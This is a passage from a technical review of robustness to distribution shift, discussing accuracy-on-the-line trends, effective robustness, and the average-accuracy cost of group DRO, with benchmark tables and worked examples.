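| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

More training, more data or different hyperparameters usually moved a model along the line without taking it off.

Camelyon17 is the main exception to the linear trend. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

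They offer a simple model that produces such a line. Two classes are normally distributed in d dimensions around opposite means, with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the means by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

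In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the right-hand side is small. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy ends up close to 81.5%, whatever its training method. But the result requires the shift to be unrelated to the features the classifier relies on. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because ERM learns to use color and the shift reverses the correlation between color and label.

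### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the line into a measure. Let β(x) now stand for the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line gives for a model with in-distribution accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

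A second measure, relative robustness, is the model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus that of the same model without the robustness method. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should raise both measures.

The following numbers are invented, based on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5 on the probit scale. They are in percent or percentage points.

| Model | In-distribution | Out of distribution | Value on the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
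|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 0 | – |
| Method A | 95.0 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 0 | +9.1 |
| Method B | 90.0 | 84.0 | 78.3 | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Method C | 80.0 | 70.0 | 63.4 | +6.6 | −8.3 |

Method A raises ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy together, as the line predicts, while method B has higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. A is still the best choice for a user who only wants correct answers on the new data. Method C has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on the new data, so it is the worst choice for that user.

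Random guessing can raise a model's effective robustness, as Miller and colleagues point out. Suppose the task has ten classes and the ordinary model answers at random half the time. Its accuracy falls to 50% in distribution and 44.2% out of distribution. The line gives an out-of-distribution accuracy of only 30.9% for a model with 50% in-distribution accuracy, so the effective robustness is about 13 points.

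Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. On test sets collected differently from ImageNet, most robustness methods gave no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on much more data, and the examples listed in the paper scored 1 to 2 points higher than predicted. This fits with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that pretraining has a large effect on feature quality. But more data did not always help, and a network trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points lower than predicted.

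*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the same measure to text, with fully fine-tuned models as the baseline.

### Where do DRO models lie?

Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line holds for models trained with ERM. They also write that DRO and several other methods do not improve on ERM for ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes) and FMoW. They cite earlier work for this second claim (WILDS, DomainBed and the study by Taori and colleagues).

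There is little support of that kind for DRO. The DomainBed study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz does not include any of the three datasets. Taori and colleagues list adversarial training, data augmentation and changed architectures as examples of their robust models, but not DRO. WILDS directly compares group DRO with ERM on FMoW, where group DRO did slightly worse in the worst region.

Even that comparison does not show where group DRO falls relative to the line, because that would also require its in-distribution accuracy. It does show that group DRO's relative robustness is −1.5 points. On the nine WILDS datasets with new domains, group DRO never beat ERM, so its relative robustness was never positive. If any of those models were above the line, they were more like method C than method B.

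The two tabular benchmarks measured DRO models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In TableShift, the robust methods' smaller drops in accuracy may count as positive effective robustness, but these methods were no more accurate on the new domains, so the smaller drops don't benefit a user.

Adversarial training is the method closest to DRO with published results on this question. It minimizes the loss under the worst small change to each image, whereas the DRO methods here reweight unaltered examples. Taori and colleagues tested it on two video datasets, scoring each model on the worst of several neighboring frames. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinarily trained network, by an average of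 8.5 and 0.7 points.

Researchers could test group DRO directly with few resources on FMoW, where out-of-distribution accuracy closely follows a linear trend with in-distribution accuracy. They could fit the trend line to ERM models of many sizes, then check whether models trained with group DRO or domain balancing lie above it, giving each method equal tuning.

### Does a gain in the worst group count?

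On data with known groups, group DRO can raise worst-group accuracy while lowering average accuracy, because rare groups barely affect the average. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 95% of examples belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one. ERM is right on 98% of the common group and 60% of the rare group, an average of 96.1%. Group DRO is right on 95% and 85%. The 25-point gain in the rare group adds 1.25 points to the average, but the 3-point loss in the common group subtracts 2.85, so the average falls to 94.5%.

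Robust training does not always reduce accuracy on the majority groups. In one test by Delzer and Bender, group DRO improved accuracy on the minority groups while accuracy on the majority groups stayed high.

We can apply Taori and colleagues' formula by treating the worst group as the out-of-distribution test set. If worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy among ERM models, the group DRO model in the example is at least 25 points above the trend, since ERM models with its lower average accuracy would do even worse on the rare group. The group DRO model also has positive relative robustness, so it resembles method B on worst-group accuracy, with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy.

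However, there may be no stable trend to depart from. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found curves instead of lines for subpopulation shifts. As accuracy elsewhere improved, worst-group accuracy rose among some models and fell among others. The ERM baseline also depends on tuning, which accounts for much of the 32-point rise in ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA between the 2019 and 2021 comparisons. Effective robustness calculated from the 2019 models would mostly measure how poorly they were tuned.

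### Inverse correlations

The line is useful for choosing a model only if higher in-distribution accuracy goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases of the reverse in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten epochs. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new hospital.

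The models differed little in their accuracy on familiar data. To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar data and then fell. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, the inverse pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

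They also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy did not have the best out-of-distribution accuracy. These experiments included ERM, class balancing and three other methods, but not group DRO.

Their theorem concerns linear regression with reliable features and spurious ones. If the noise in a spurious feature changes enough between the two distributions, adding that feature lowers the in-distribution loss and raises the out-of-distribution loss. For example, let the target be the sum of a reliable feature and noise with variance 1. The spurious feature equals the target plus separate noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 in training. Using only the reliable feature gives a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. If we fit a regression with both features to the training distribution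 and the spurious feature's noise then changes to a standard deviation of s, the error is

$$0.04 + 0.64\,s^2$$

The error is 0.2 in-distribution. At s = 1, the spurious feature is less reliable and the error rises to 0.68, but using the feature still helps. It does harm only when s exceeds about 1.22, and at s = 3 the error is 5.8. Mild shifts can therefore produce a positive correlation even among models that rely on spurious features.

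Teney and colleagues warn that researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy will discard those with the best out-of-distribution accuracy when the two conflict. Selecting models this way could hide a benefit of DRO. DomainBed provides a partial check. Group DRO's average accuracy was still slightly below ERM's when models were selected with data from the hidden domain.

### Noisy labels

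Label errors can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, then tested them on data where color was a weaker guide to the label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on this data when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW with an artificial correlation between region and label. Without label noise, the accuracies were positively correlated. The correlation became negative when the researchers added noise with a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted all the labels. It was weaker but still positive among networks that early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size kept from fitting every noisy label.

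For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that three conditions together make errors likely after a shift:

- The classifier gives each of n irrelevant features a weight between τ and M in absolute value.
- The shift moves those features, on average, by at least γ in the direction that lowers the classifier's output. This average counts features in proportion to their weights.
- No output for an example classified as positive exceeds τγn.

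If the shifts in individual features are independent, with spread σ, and C is the highest output, the probability that a positive example changes sides is at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

If a classifier with a highest output of 3 uses 100 irrelevant features, each with a weight of 0.1, an average shift of 0.5 and a spread of 1, the shift lowers the output by 5 on average, and the bound is 86%. With 200 such features, the bound is over 99.99%. Each feature matters little on its own, so in-distribution accuracy can stay high while the classifier depends on many of them. Memorizing wrong labels encourages this dependence. In a linear simulation with label noise, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

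The result may help explain why group DRO was more accurate than ERM on the reversed domain in Qiao and Low's experiments on Colored MNIST, since it also memorized fewer wrong labels. But the inverse correlation depends on fitting the training data perfectly, and ERM can also avoid that with early stopping or a strong penalty.

### Can benchmarks on the line test for spurious correlations?

On many benchmarks, the models with the highest ordinary accuracy also do best after a shift, even though they should often fail if relying on spurious features hurts accuracy there. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make spurious features harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and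 show that accuracy before and after the shift should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. They consider most leading benchmarks unsuitable for testing methods that remove spurious correlations, because those benchmarks do show such a correlation.

The regression example shows how a benchmark could fail in this way. If the benchmark's test data have s = 1, the model that uses the spurious feature performs better, and a method that removes the feature looks useless. At s = 3, the same method would prevent most of the error.

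Defenders of the line can answer part of this criticism well. Miller and colleagues never claimed that every shift follows a line. They listed Camelyon17 as an exception before Teney and colleagues studied it, and they reject the idea that researchers should work only on in-distribution performance. The reversal on FMoW appeared only after researchers added both a spurious correlation and wrong labels. A benchmark that is unsuitable for testing spurious correlations can still represent shifts that users face. The satellite and wildlife images come from real applications, and for shifts like those, a more accurate ordinary model is a sensible choice.

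This reply is weaker if the line hides failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks for subsets in which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples. They show that a clean line for the whole test set can hide large failures within it. They do not show how often a deployed model would meet such data, because the search looked for this pattern.

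The dispute shows why effective robustness is hard to use for evaluating DRO. The measure is most precise on benchmarks where ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy follow a clean line, but those benchmarks may have no harmful spurious correlation for group DRO to correct. When a benchmark does have one, the line may be missing, and researchers then have to compare out-of-distribution or worst-group accuracy directly. For future benchmarks, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious correlation without researchers editing the data.

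*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST favor methods that use group information because their spurious signals are simple and change strongly, while the subtler, higher-dimensional shifts in DomainBed may not. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, ERM reached 69.0% out-of-distribution accuracy, and a network that saw the digits in gray reached 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. More ordinary data thus closed most of the gap that was available to a robust method, though this comparison did not include group DRO.

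## What does worst-group robustness cost in average accuracy?

Group DRO usually lowers average accuracy by a few points. The table gives average test accuracy, in percent, from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 comparison, in which group DRO beat ERM by 11 to 41 points in the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
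| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Sampling error is only 0.1 to 0.3 points here, so the choice of test examples can't explain the losses in average accuracy. The losses are much smaller than the gains in the worst group, but on Waterbirds the average error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

On CelebA and MultiNLI, upweighting the rare groups lowered average accuracy about as much as group DRO did, so the worst-case objective caused no further loss. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 1.6 points lower with group DRO than with upweighting, probably because of group DRO's correction for group size. In a separate test with a strong L2 penalty, that correction lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Without the correction, group DRO was only 0.4 points below the ERM score in the table.

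### How common must the rare group be?

Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test data, so a model that is worse on the original mix can be better on another. For CelebA, we can estimate the share of blond men at which the two models have the same average accuracy. The estimate assumes that blond men are the worst group for both models and make up 0.85% of the original test data, as they do in training. It also assumes that each model's accuracy on blond men, and on everyone else, stays the same when the share of blond men changes.

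The average is a weighted sum of the accuracy on blond men and the accuracy on everyone else, so we can solve for the latter:

$$\text{ERM: } \frac{94.9 - 0.0085 \times 47.8}{0.9915} \approx 95.3 \qquad \text{Group DRO: } \frac{92.9 - 0.0085 \times 88.9}{0.9915} \approx 92.9$$

Group DRO therefore gains 41.1 points on blond men and loses about 2.37 on everyone else. If blond men make up a share p of the new data, the gain and the loss cancel when

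$$41.1\,p = 2.37\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{2.37}{41.1 + 2.37} \approx 0.055$$

Group DRO is more accurate overall once blond men exceed about 5.5% of cases, more than six times their share in the training data. This estimate is sensitive to the gap in average accuracy. The break-even share would be 4.3% if the true gap were 1.5 points instead of 2.0, and 6.5% if it were 2.5 points.

The share of blond men needed for group DRO to raise average accuracy depends even more on how well the ERM model is tuned. In the 2021 comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by only 7.2 points. If it still lost 2.37 points on everyone else, blond men would have to make up about a quarter of the data. But the better-tuned ERM model may also have lost some average accuracy, which would lower that share.

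### Limited capacity and fewer effective examples

One reason worst-group robustness can lower average accuracy is that a limited model may be unable to fit every group at once. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give an example in which the majority and minority need different decision boundaries. A linear classifier gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right when trained with ERM, and 83% and 82% when trained with DRO. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the minority were 10% of the population, DRO would lower the average from 93.1% to 82.9%. It would raise the average only if the minority were more than about 37% of the population.

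A more flexible model might follow both boundaries and avoid having to choose between them. Large networks have that flexibility, but group DRO usually helps them only with strong regularization, which makes them less flexible. With standard settings on CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% for ERM and 94.7% for group DRO, and worst-group accuracy was the same for both. The trade-off appeared only with regularization.

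Another source of the cost is that unequal weights make the training set behave like a smaller one. For estimating a weighted average loss, examples with weights q_i that sum to 1 are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

equally weighted examples. If each of the four groups in Waterbirds gets a quarter of the weight, the 4,795 training images are worth about 650. On CelebA, the 162,770 images are worth at most about 22,000, because the 1,387 blond men carry a quarter of the weight. A network doesn't learn in the same way as an average, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

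The CelebA results with a strong penalty suggest that this second source matters more there. Group DRO's average accuracy was 0.7 points below ERM's on the training images (95.0% against 95.7%) and 2.3 points below on the test images (93.5% against 95.8%). More than two-thirds of the test gap therefore appeared only on new images, as one would expect from a smaller effective sample.

### Groups with noisy labels

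A group can also have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict or its labels are unreliable. No model can remove that part of the loss, but group DRO still gives the group the most weight if its loss is the highest.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two groups. Every value in the clean group is 0.1. In the noisy group, half the values are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5. The model predicts a single number for both groups, the loss is squared error, and the two candidates are 0.3 and 0.6. The table also shows each candidate's regret, which is its loss on a group minus the lowest loss either candidate achieves on that group.

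| Prediction | Loss, clean group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, clean group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6 because this lowers the highest loss from 0.29 to 0.26. The loss falls by 0.03 on the noisy group but rises by 0.21 on the clean one.

The problem gets worse if the model can predict any number. The noisy group's loss is then at least 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when the model predicts 0.5. At that prediction, the clean group's loss is at most 0.25 for any clean-group value between 0 and 1. DRO therefore predicts 0.5 whatever the clean group's value is.

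Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss. With known groups, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \right\}$$

Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3 here, both from the two candidates and when any number is allowed. It also corrects group DRO's prediction in the earlier loan default example, which was a default rate of 40% because 2010 was the hardest year to predict. Each year's regret is the squared distance between the prediction and that year's rate, so minimizing the largest regret gives 30%, the same as ERM.

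Minimizing the largest regret can also fail, as a second example in the paper shows. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, model B has 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has 0.51 and 0.4. The largest regrets are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.51 for C, so minimizing regret selects B. But C is almost as good as B on the first group and far better on the second. Group DRO selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Minimizing regret fails here because regret on the first group is measured against A's loss of 0, which only a model that fails completely on the second group can reach. The method also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of examples.

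### Choosing what to subtract

The regret objective is one case of a more general formula that Słowik and Bottou had studied a year earlier. Their calibrated DRO subtracts a constant r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \right\}$$

These constants determine which group counts as the worst, and therefore what DRO optimizes. If they are all equal, the result is ordinary group DRO. Słowik and Bottou warn that a group photographed with bad cameras could then dominate training, which would improve performance slightly for that group and reduce it greatly for all the others. Setting each group's constant to the lowest loss achievable on that group alone gives the regret objective. Sagawa and colleagues use a correction for group size that works in the opposite direction, because it adds to the losses of small groups.

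Even ERM is a case of calibrated DRO. If each r_g is set to an ERM model's own loss on group g, every difference between group loss and r_g is zero. Another model could make the largest difference negative only by having a lower loss on every group. Its average loss would then be lower too, which is impossible if the ERM model has the lowest average. The same argument works for any fixed weighting of the groups. Słowik and Bottou prove a version of this for local minima, and extend the earlier link between group DRO and fixed weights to calibrated DRO.

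The choice of constants therefore depends on which differences between groups the user is willing to accept, and can't be settled by mathematics alone. A high baseline may reflect unavoidable noise, or it may reflect a speech recognizer that had too few recordings of an accent. In the second case, subtracting the baseline would make the poor performance look acceptable and reduce the pressure to fix it. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first estimating the best achievable performance for each group. If it is unacceptable for some group, DRO won't help, because no single model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. The developer should collect better data or change the model instead.

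These baselines are hardest to estimate for small groups. Słowik and Bottou suggest training on the group plus the rest of the data, with the rest given a lower weight chosen by validation performance on the group. This still requires enough validation examples from the group to measure that performance reliably.

### Guarding against distributions that won't occur

The losses in average accuracy described so far can occur even if every distribution in the uncertainty set is realistic. Conservatism is a separate problem, in which training reduces performance to protect against distributions that will never occur. Shrinking the set can remove this loss, but it can't correct noisy labels or make a limited model fit two conflicting groups.

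Group DRO optimizes for the worst case over every mixture of groups, including one made up entirely of blond men. If a developer knows that blond men will stay below 5% of cases and that the other groups will keep their relative proportions, the break-even calculation shows that the 2019 ERM model is more accurate overall on every mixture that can occur. Choosing group DRO for its overall accuracy would then be too conservative, but it could still be the right choice for someone who wants the system to work for blond men however few there are.

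One way to make DRO less conservative is to limit how far the group proportions can move from those in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes such a limit in its general formula but drops it in the experiments, on the grounds that studies of spurious correlations normally assume no reliable knowledge of future proportions and measure worst-group accuracy anyway. That is consistent with the benchmarks, but a hospital or bank often has some idea of how much its population could change.

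Divergence balls raise a similar question about the radius. Sagawa and colleagues note that very small balls, with a radius proportional to 1/n for n examples, act as regularization, while larger ones can be too pessimistic. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) studies how to choose the size of the uncertainty set. The usual practice is to choose the size with the best estimated average performance on new data, but tuning only for average performance tends to leave a robust method with little robustness. The paper describes DRO's average reward in two examples as underwhelming, but suggests that the average may be the wrong way to judge it.

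### Precision and predicted probabilities

Robust training can also reduce precision, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. Worst-group accuracy on blond men measures how many of them the model finds, not how many dark-haired men it wrongly calls blond. As an example with invented error counts, take 1,000 men, of whom 20 are blond, as in CelebA. If ERM finds 10 of the blond men and wrongly labels 10 others blond, its precision, the share of its "blond" predictions that are correct, is 50%. If a robust model finds 18 but wrongly labels 49 others, worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, while precision falls to 27%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found in *Change is Hard* that worst-group accuracy can conflict with other metrics.

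Changing the weights can also distort predicted probabilities. If training gives blond and dark-haired men equal total weight, a model should give a 50% probability of being blond to a man whose photograph reveals nothing about his hair. In the original population, the correct probability is 2%, and a prediction of 90% should likewise be about 16%. A developer who knows the true proportions can correct for this, but group DRO is meant for cases where they are uncertain.

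In 2018, Hu and colleagues found direct evidence that divergence-ball DRO reduces confidence, in experiments with linear models on the Adult dataset. Neither those experiments nor the 2019 accuracy figures show how group DRO affects a deep network's predicted probabilities.

### Adjusting the trade-off after training

Some of the benefit of robust training may be available without retraining. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply a trained model's score for each class by its own constant and predict the class with the highest scaled score. Raising the constant for "blond" makes the model predict it more often. They choose the constants on validation data with group labels. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CelebA, in percent, averaged over three runs.

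| Method | Average | Worst group | Highest average after scaling | Highest worst group after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.5 | 34.5 | 95.8 | 82.8 |
| Class subsampling | 94.5 | 65.7 | 95.3 | 80.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.2 | 88.4 | 93.9 | 89.7 |

Scaling closed about nine tenths of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and unscaled group DRO. But the last two columns use different constants, so no single ERM model had both 95.8% average accuracy and 82.8% worst-group accuracy.

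To compare whole trade-off curves, Seo and Han find the best worst-group accuracy available at each level of average accuracy and combine the results into one score. Group DRO scored 87.3 and ERM 83.0, so group DRO improved the trade-off in a way that scaling could not. When they replaced worst-group accuracy with the mean accuracy over the four groups, the two methods scored almost the same, at 88.3 and 88.1.

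CelebA suits this method because its worst group belongs to the rare class. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background tends to mislabel waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Raising the score for "waterbird" corrects the first mistake but makes the second more common. Seo and Han also propose a version that divides images into 20 clusters by their features and uses different constants for each cluster. It raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.2%, about the same as unscaled group DRO.

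### Methods that claim to avoid the trade-off

Several recent papers report better worst-group performance without lower average accuracy, but the claim depends on the baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds penalties to the features a network learns. On CelebA, a penalty aimed at spurious features raised average accuracy from 91.4% to 92.5% and worst-group accuracy from 89.0% to 91.1%, compared with the same method without penalties. Both gains are larger than the reported variation. But 92.5% is still below the 94.9% and 95.5% that ERM reached in the studies above, so the penalty seems to have reduced the loss in average accuracy without eliminating it. This comparison is approximate because the studies used different set-ups.

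The mixture of experts that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 has a better claim to preserving average performance, because they compared it with ordinary networks trained on the same data. The version that gates on all attributes had an overall mean squared error of 0.7200 on the law school data, compared with 0.7196 for an ordinary network, and 0.0204 compared with 0.0205 on the crime data. On the census survey, its error was higher than the ordinary network's both overall (0.0047 compared with 0.0044) and in the worst group, so only the first two datasets support the claim. The small difference in overall error on those two is unsurprising, because only 5% of the training objective was on the worst group.

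*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for shifts within groups as well as between them. On a version of Adult with a shift related to education, it reports that its method had the highest average accuracy (71.5%) and worst-group accuracy (61.3%) of those compared. ERM's worst-group accuracy was close to zero in the paper's tests, so the results show an advantage under severe shifts but give little evidence about the cost when the data hardly change.

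Retraining only the last layer may be the way to limit the loss in average accuracy with the least compute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that the method's average accuracy was generally similar to ERM's on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. This fits the evidence that ERM networks often learn the relevant features already. A new last layer can use those features differently, so the network doesn't have to relearn them from a smaller effective sample.

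## Which distribution shifts can robust training protect against?

Group DRO protects against one kind of distribution shift, a change in the proportions of the training groups, but it lowers average accuracy somewhat. How much it helps in practice depends on how closely the real shift matches this kind.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose the test distribution Q is a mixture of the training groups with proportions q_g. As *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* also notes, the expected loss on Q is then a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

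$$R(\theta, Q) = \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta) = \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta) \right\}$$

Here L̂_g is the training loss of group g, and δ_g is its generalization gap, meaning its true loss minus its training loss. The bound holds for every model, including one trained with ERM, and group DRO is only meant to make the right-hand side small. The same reasoning applies to error rates, so a model that is right on at least 86% of every group is right on at least 86% of any mixture of the groups.

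The bound fails if some test examples come from a group that nobody listed. If the worst listed group has an error rate of 10% and a fifth of the test data come from an unlisted group, the overall error can be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. Group DRO may do worse than ERM on the unlisted group.

Robust training can also fail if the makeup of a listed group changes. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds on land are ducks and 10% are gulls, and a model misclassifies 5% of the ducks and 40% of the gulls. The group's error rate is 8.5%. If all the waterbirds on land are gulls next year, the error rate rises to 40%, even if the group's share of the data stays the same.

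The guarantee covers a change in the relation between input and label if new group proportions alone cause it. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land. If images of both are equally likely to be too blurred to identify, a blurred bird on land has a 1.6% chance of being a waterbird. If the groups become equally common, that chance rises to 50%, but the guarantee still holds because only the proportions changed. If biologists reclassify a species, its images move from one group to another. This changes the images within both groups, so the guarantee no longer applies. Changes in the relation between input and label caused most of the large drops in accuracy between places in the tabular data.

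The remaining condition concerns the number of examples. Group DRO lowers the training losses, but the guarantee depends on the true ones, which can be much higher in a small group that the network has memorized. Held-out examples provide a more reliable bound. For a model chosen without using them, the true error rate on a group exceeds the rate measured on n examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

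with 95% confidence. This margin is 2 percentage points for 3,498 examples but 16 points for 56.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

*Change is Hard*, the 2023 benchmark that uses worst-class accuracy for model selection, has the broadest evidence on which shifts robust methods handle. It describes an input by its core features, which determine the label, and its attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

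$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Under the benchmark's assumptions, the first factor stays the same after the shift, while the attribute factor and the class proportions P(y) may change. In the Waterbirds training data, 23% of the birds are waterbirds. About 95% of waterbirds appear over water, compared with 26% of all birds. If we ignore the bird itself, a water background multiplies the probability that the bird is a waterbird by 0.95/0.26 ≈ 3.7, from 23% to 85%. In the test data, half of each class appears over water, so the factor is 1 and the background gives no information about the class.

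The benchmark distinguishes four types of shift:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing.
- In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not in testing.
- In class imbalance, the same is true of the classes.
- In attribute generalization, the test data contain attribute values that are absent from training.

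If each combination of class and attribute is a group, and the distribution within each group stays the same, mixtures of groups can reproduce all of these shifts except attribute generalization, which involves attribute values missing from the training data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the best one with three random seeds, training over 10,000 models in all. In their main comparison, no method had attribute labels, so group DRO used the classes as its groups. The algorithms consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they improved little for attribute imbalance, and performance tended to get worse for attribute generalization.

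Across 12 datasets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. Resampling the classes gave 64.3%, and retraining the last layer gave the best result, 66.2%. More than half of group DRO's gain came from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Resampling reached 74.3% there. On the other 11 datasets, group DRO gained an average of 2 points.

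### What attribute labels change

The researchers also ran the methods with attribute labels. For these runs, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test data, which makes all the resulting scores optimistic. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) with and without the labels. The last column gives the better of the group resampling and group reweighting scores, which slightly favors balancing.

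| Dataset | Types of shift | No attribute labels: ERM | Group DRO on classes | With labels: ERM | Group DRO | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
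| CivilComments | Both imbalances | 63.2 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 72.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| NICO++, objects in six contexts | Both imbalances, attribute generalization | 35.0 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| ImageNetBG, objects on new backgrounds | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

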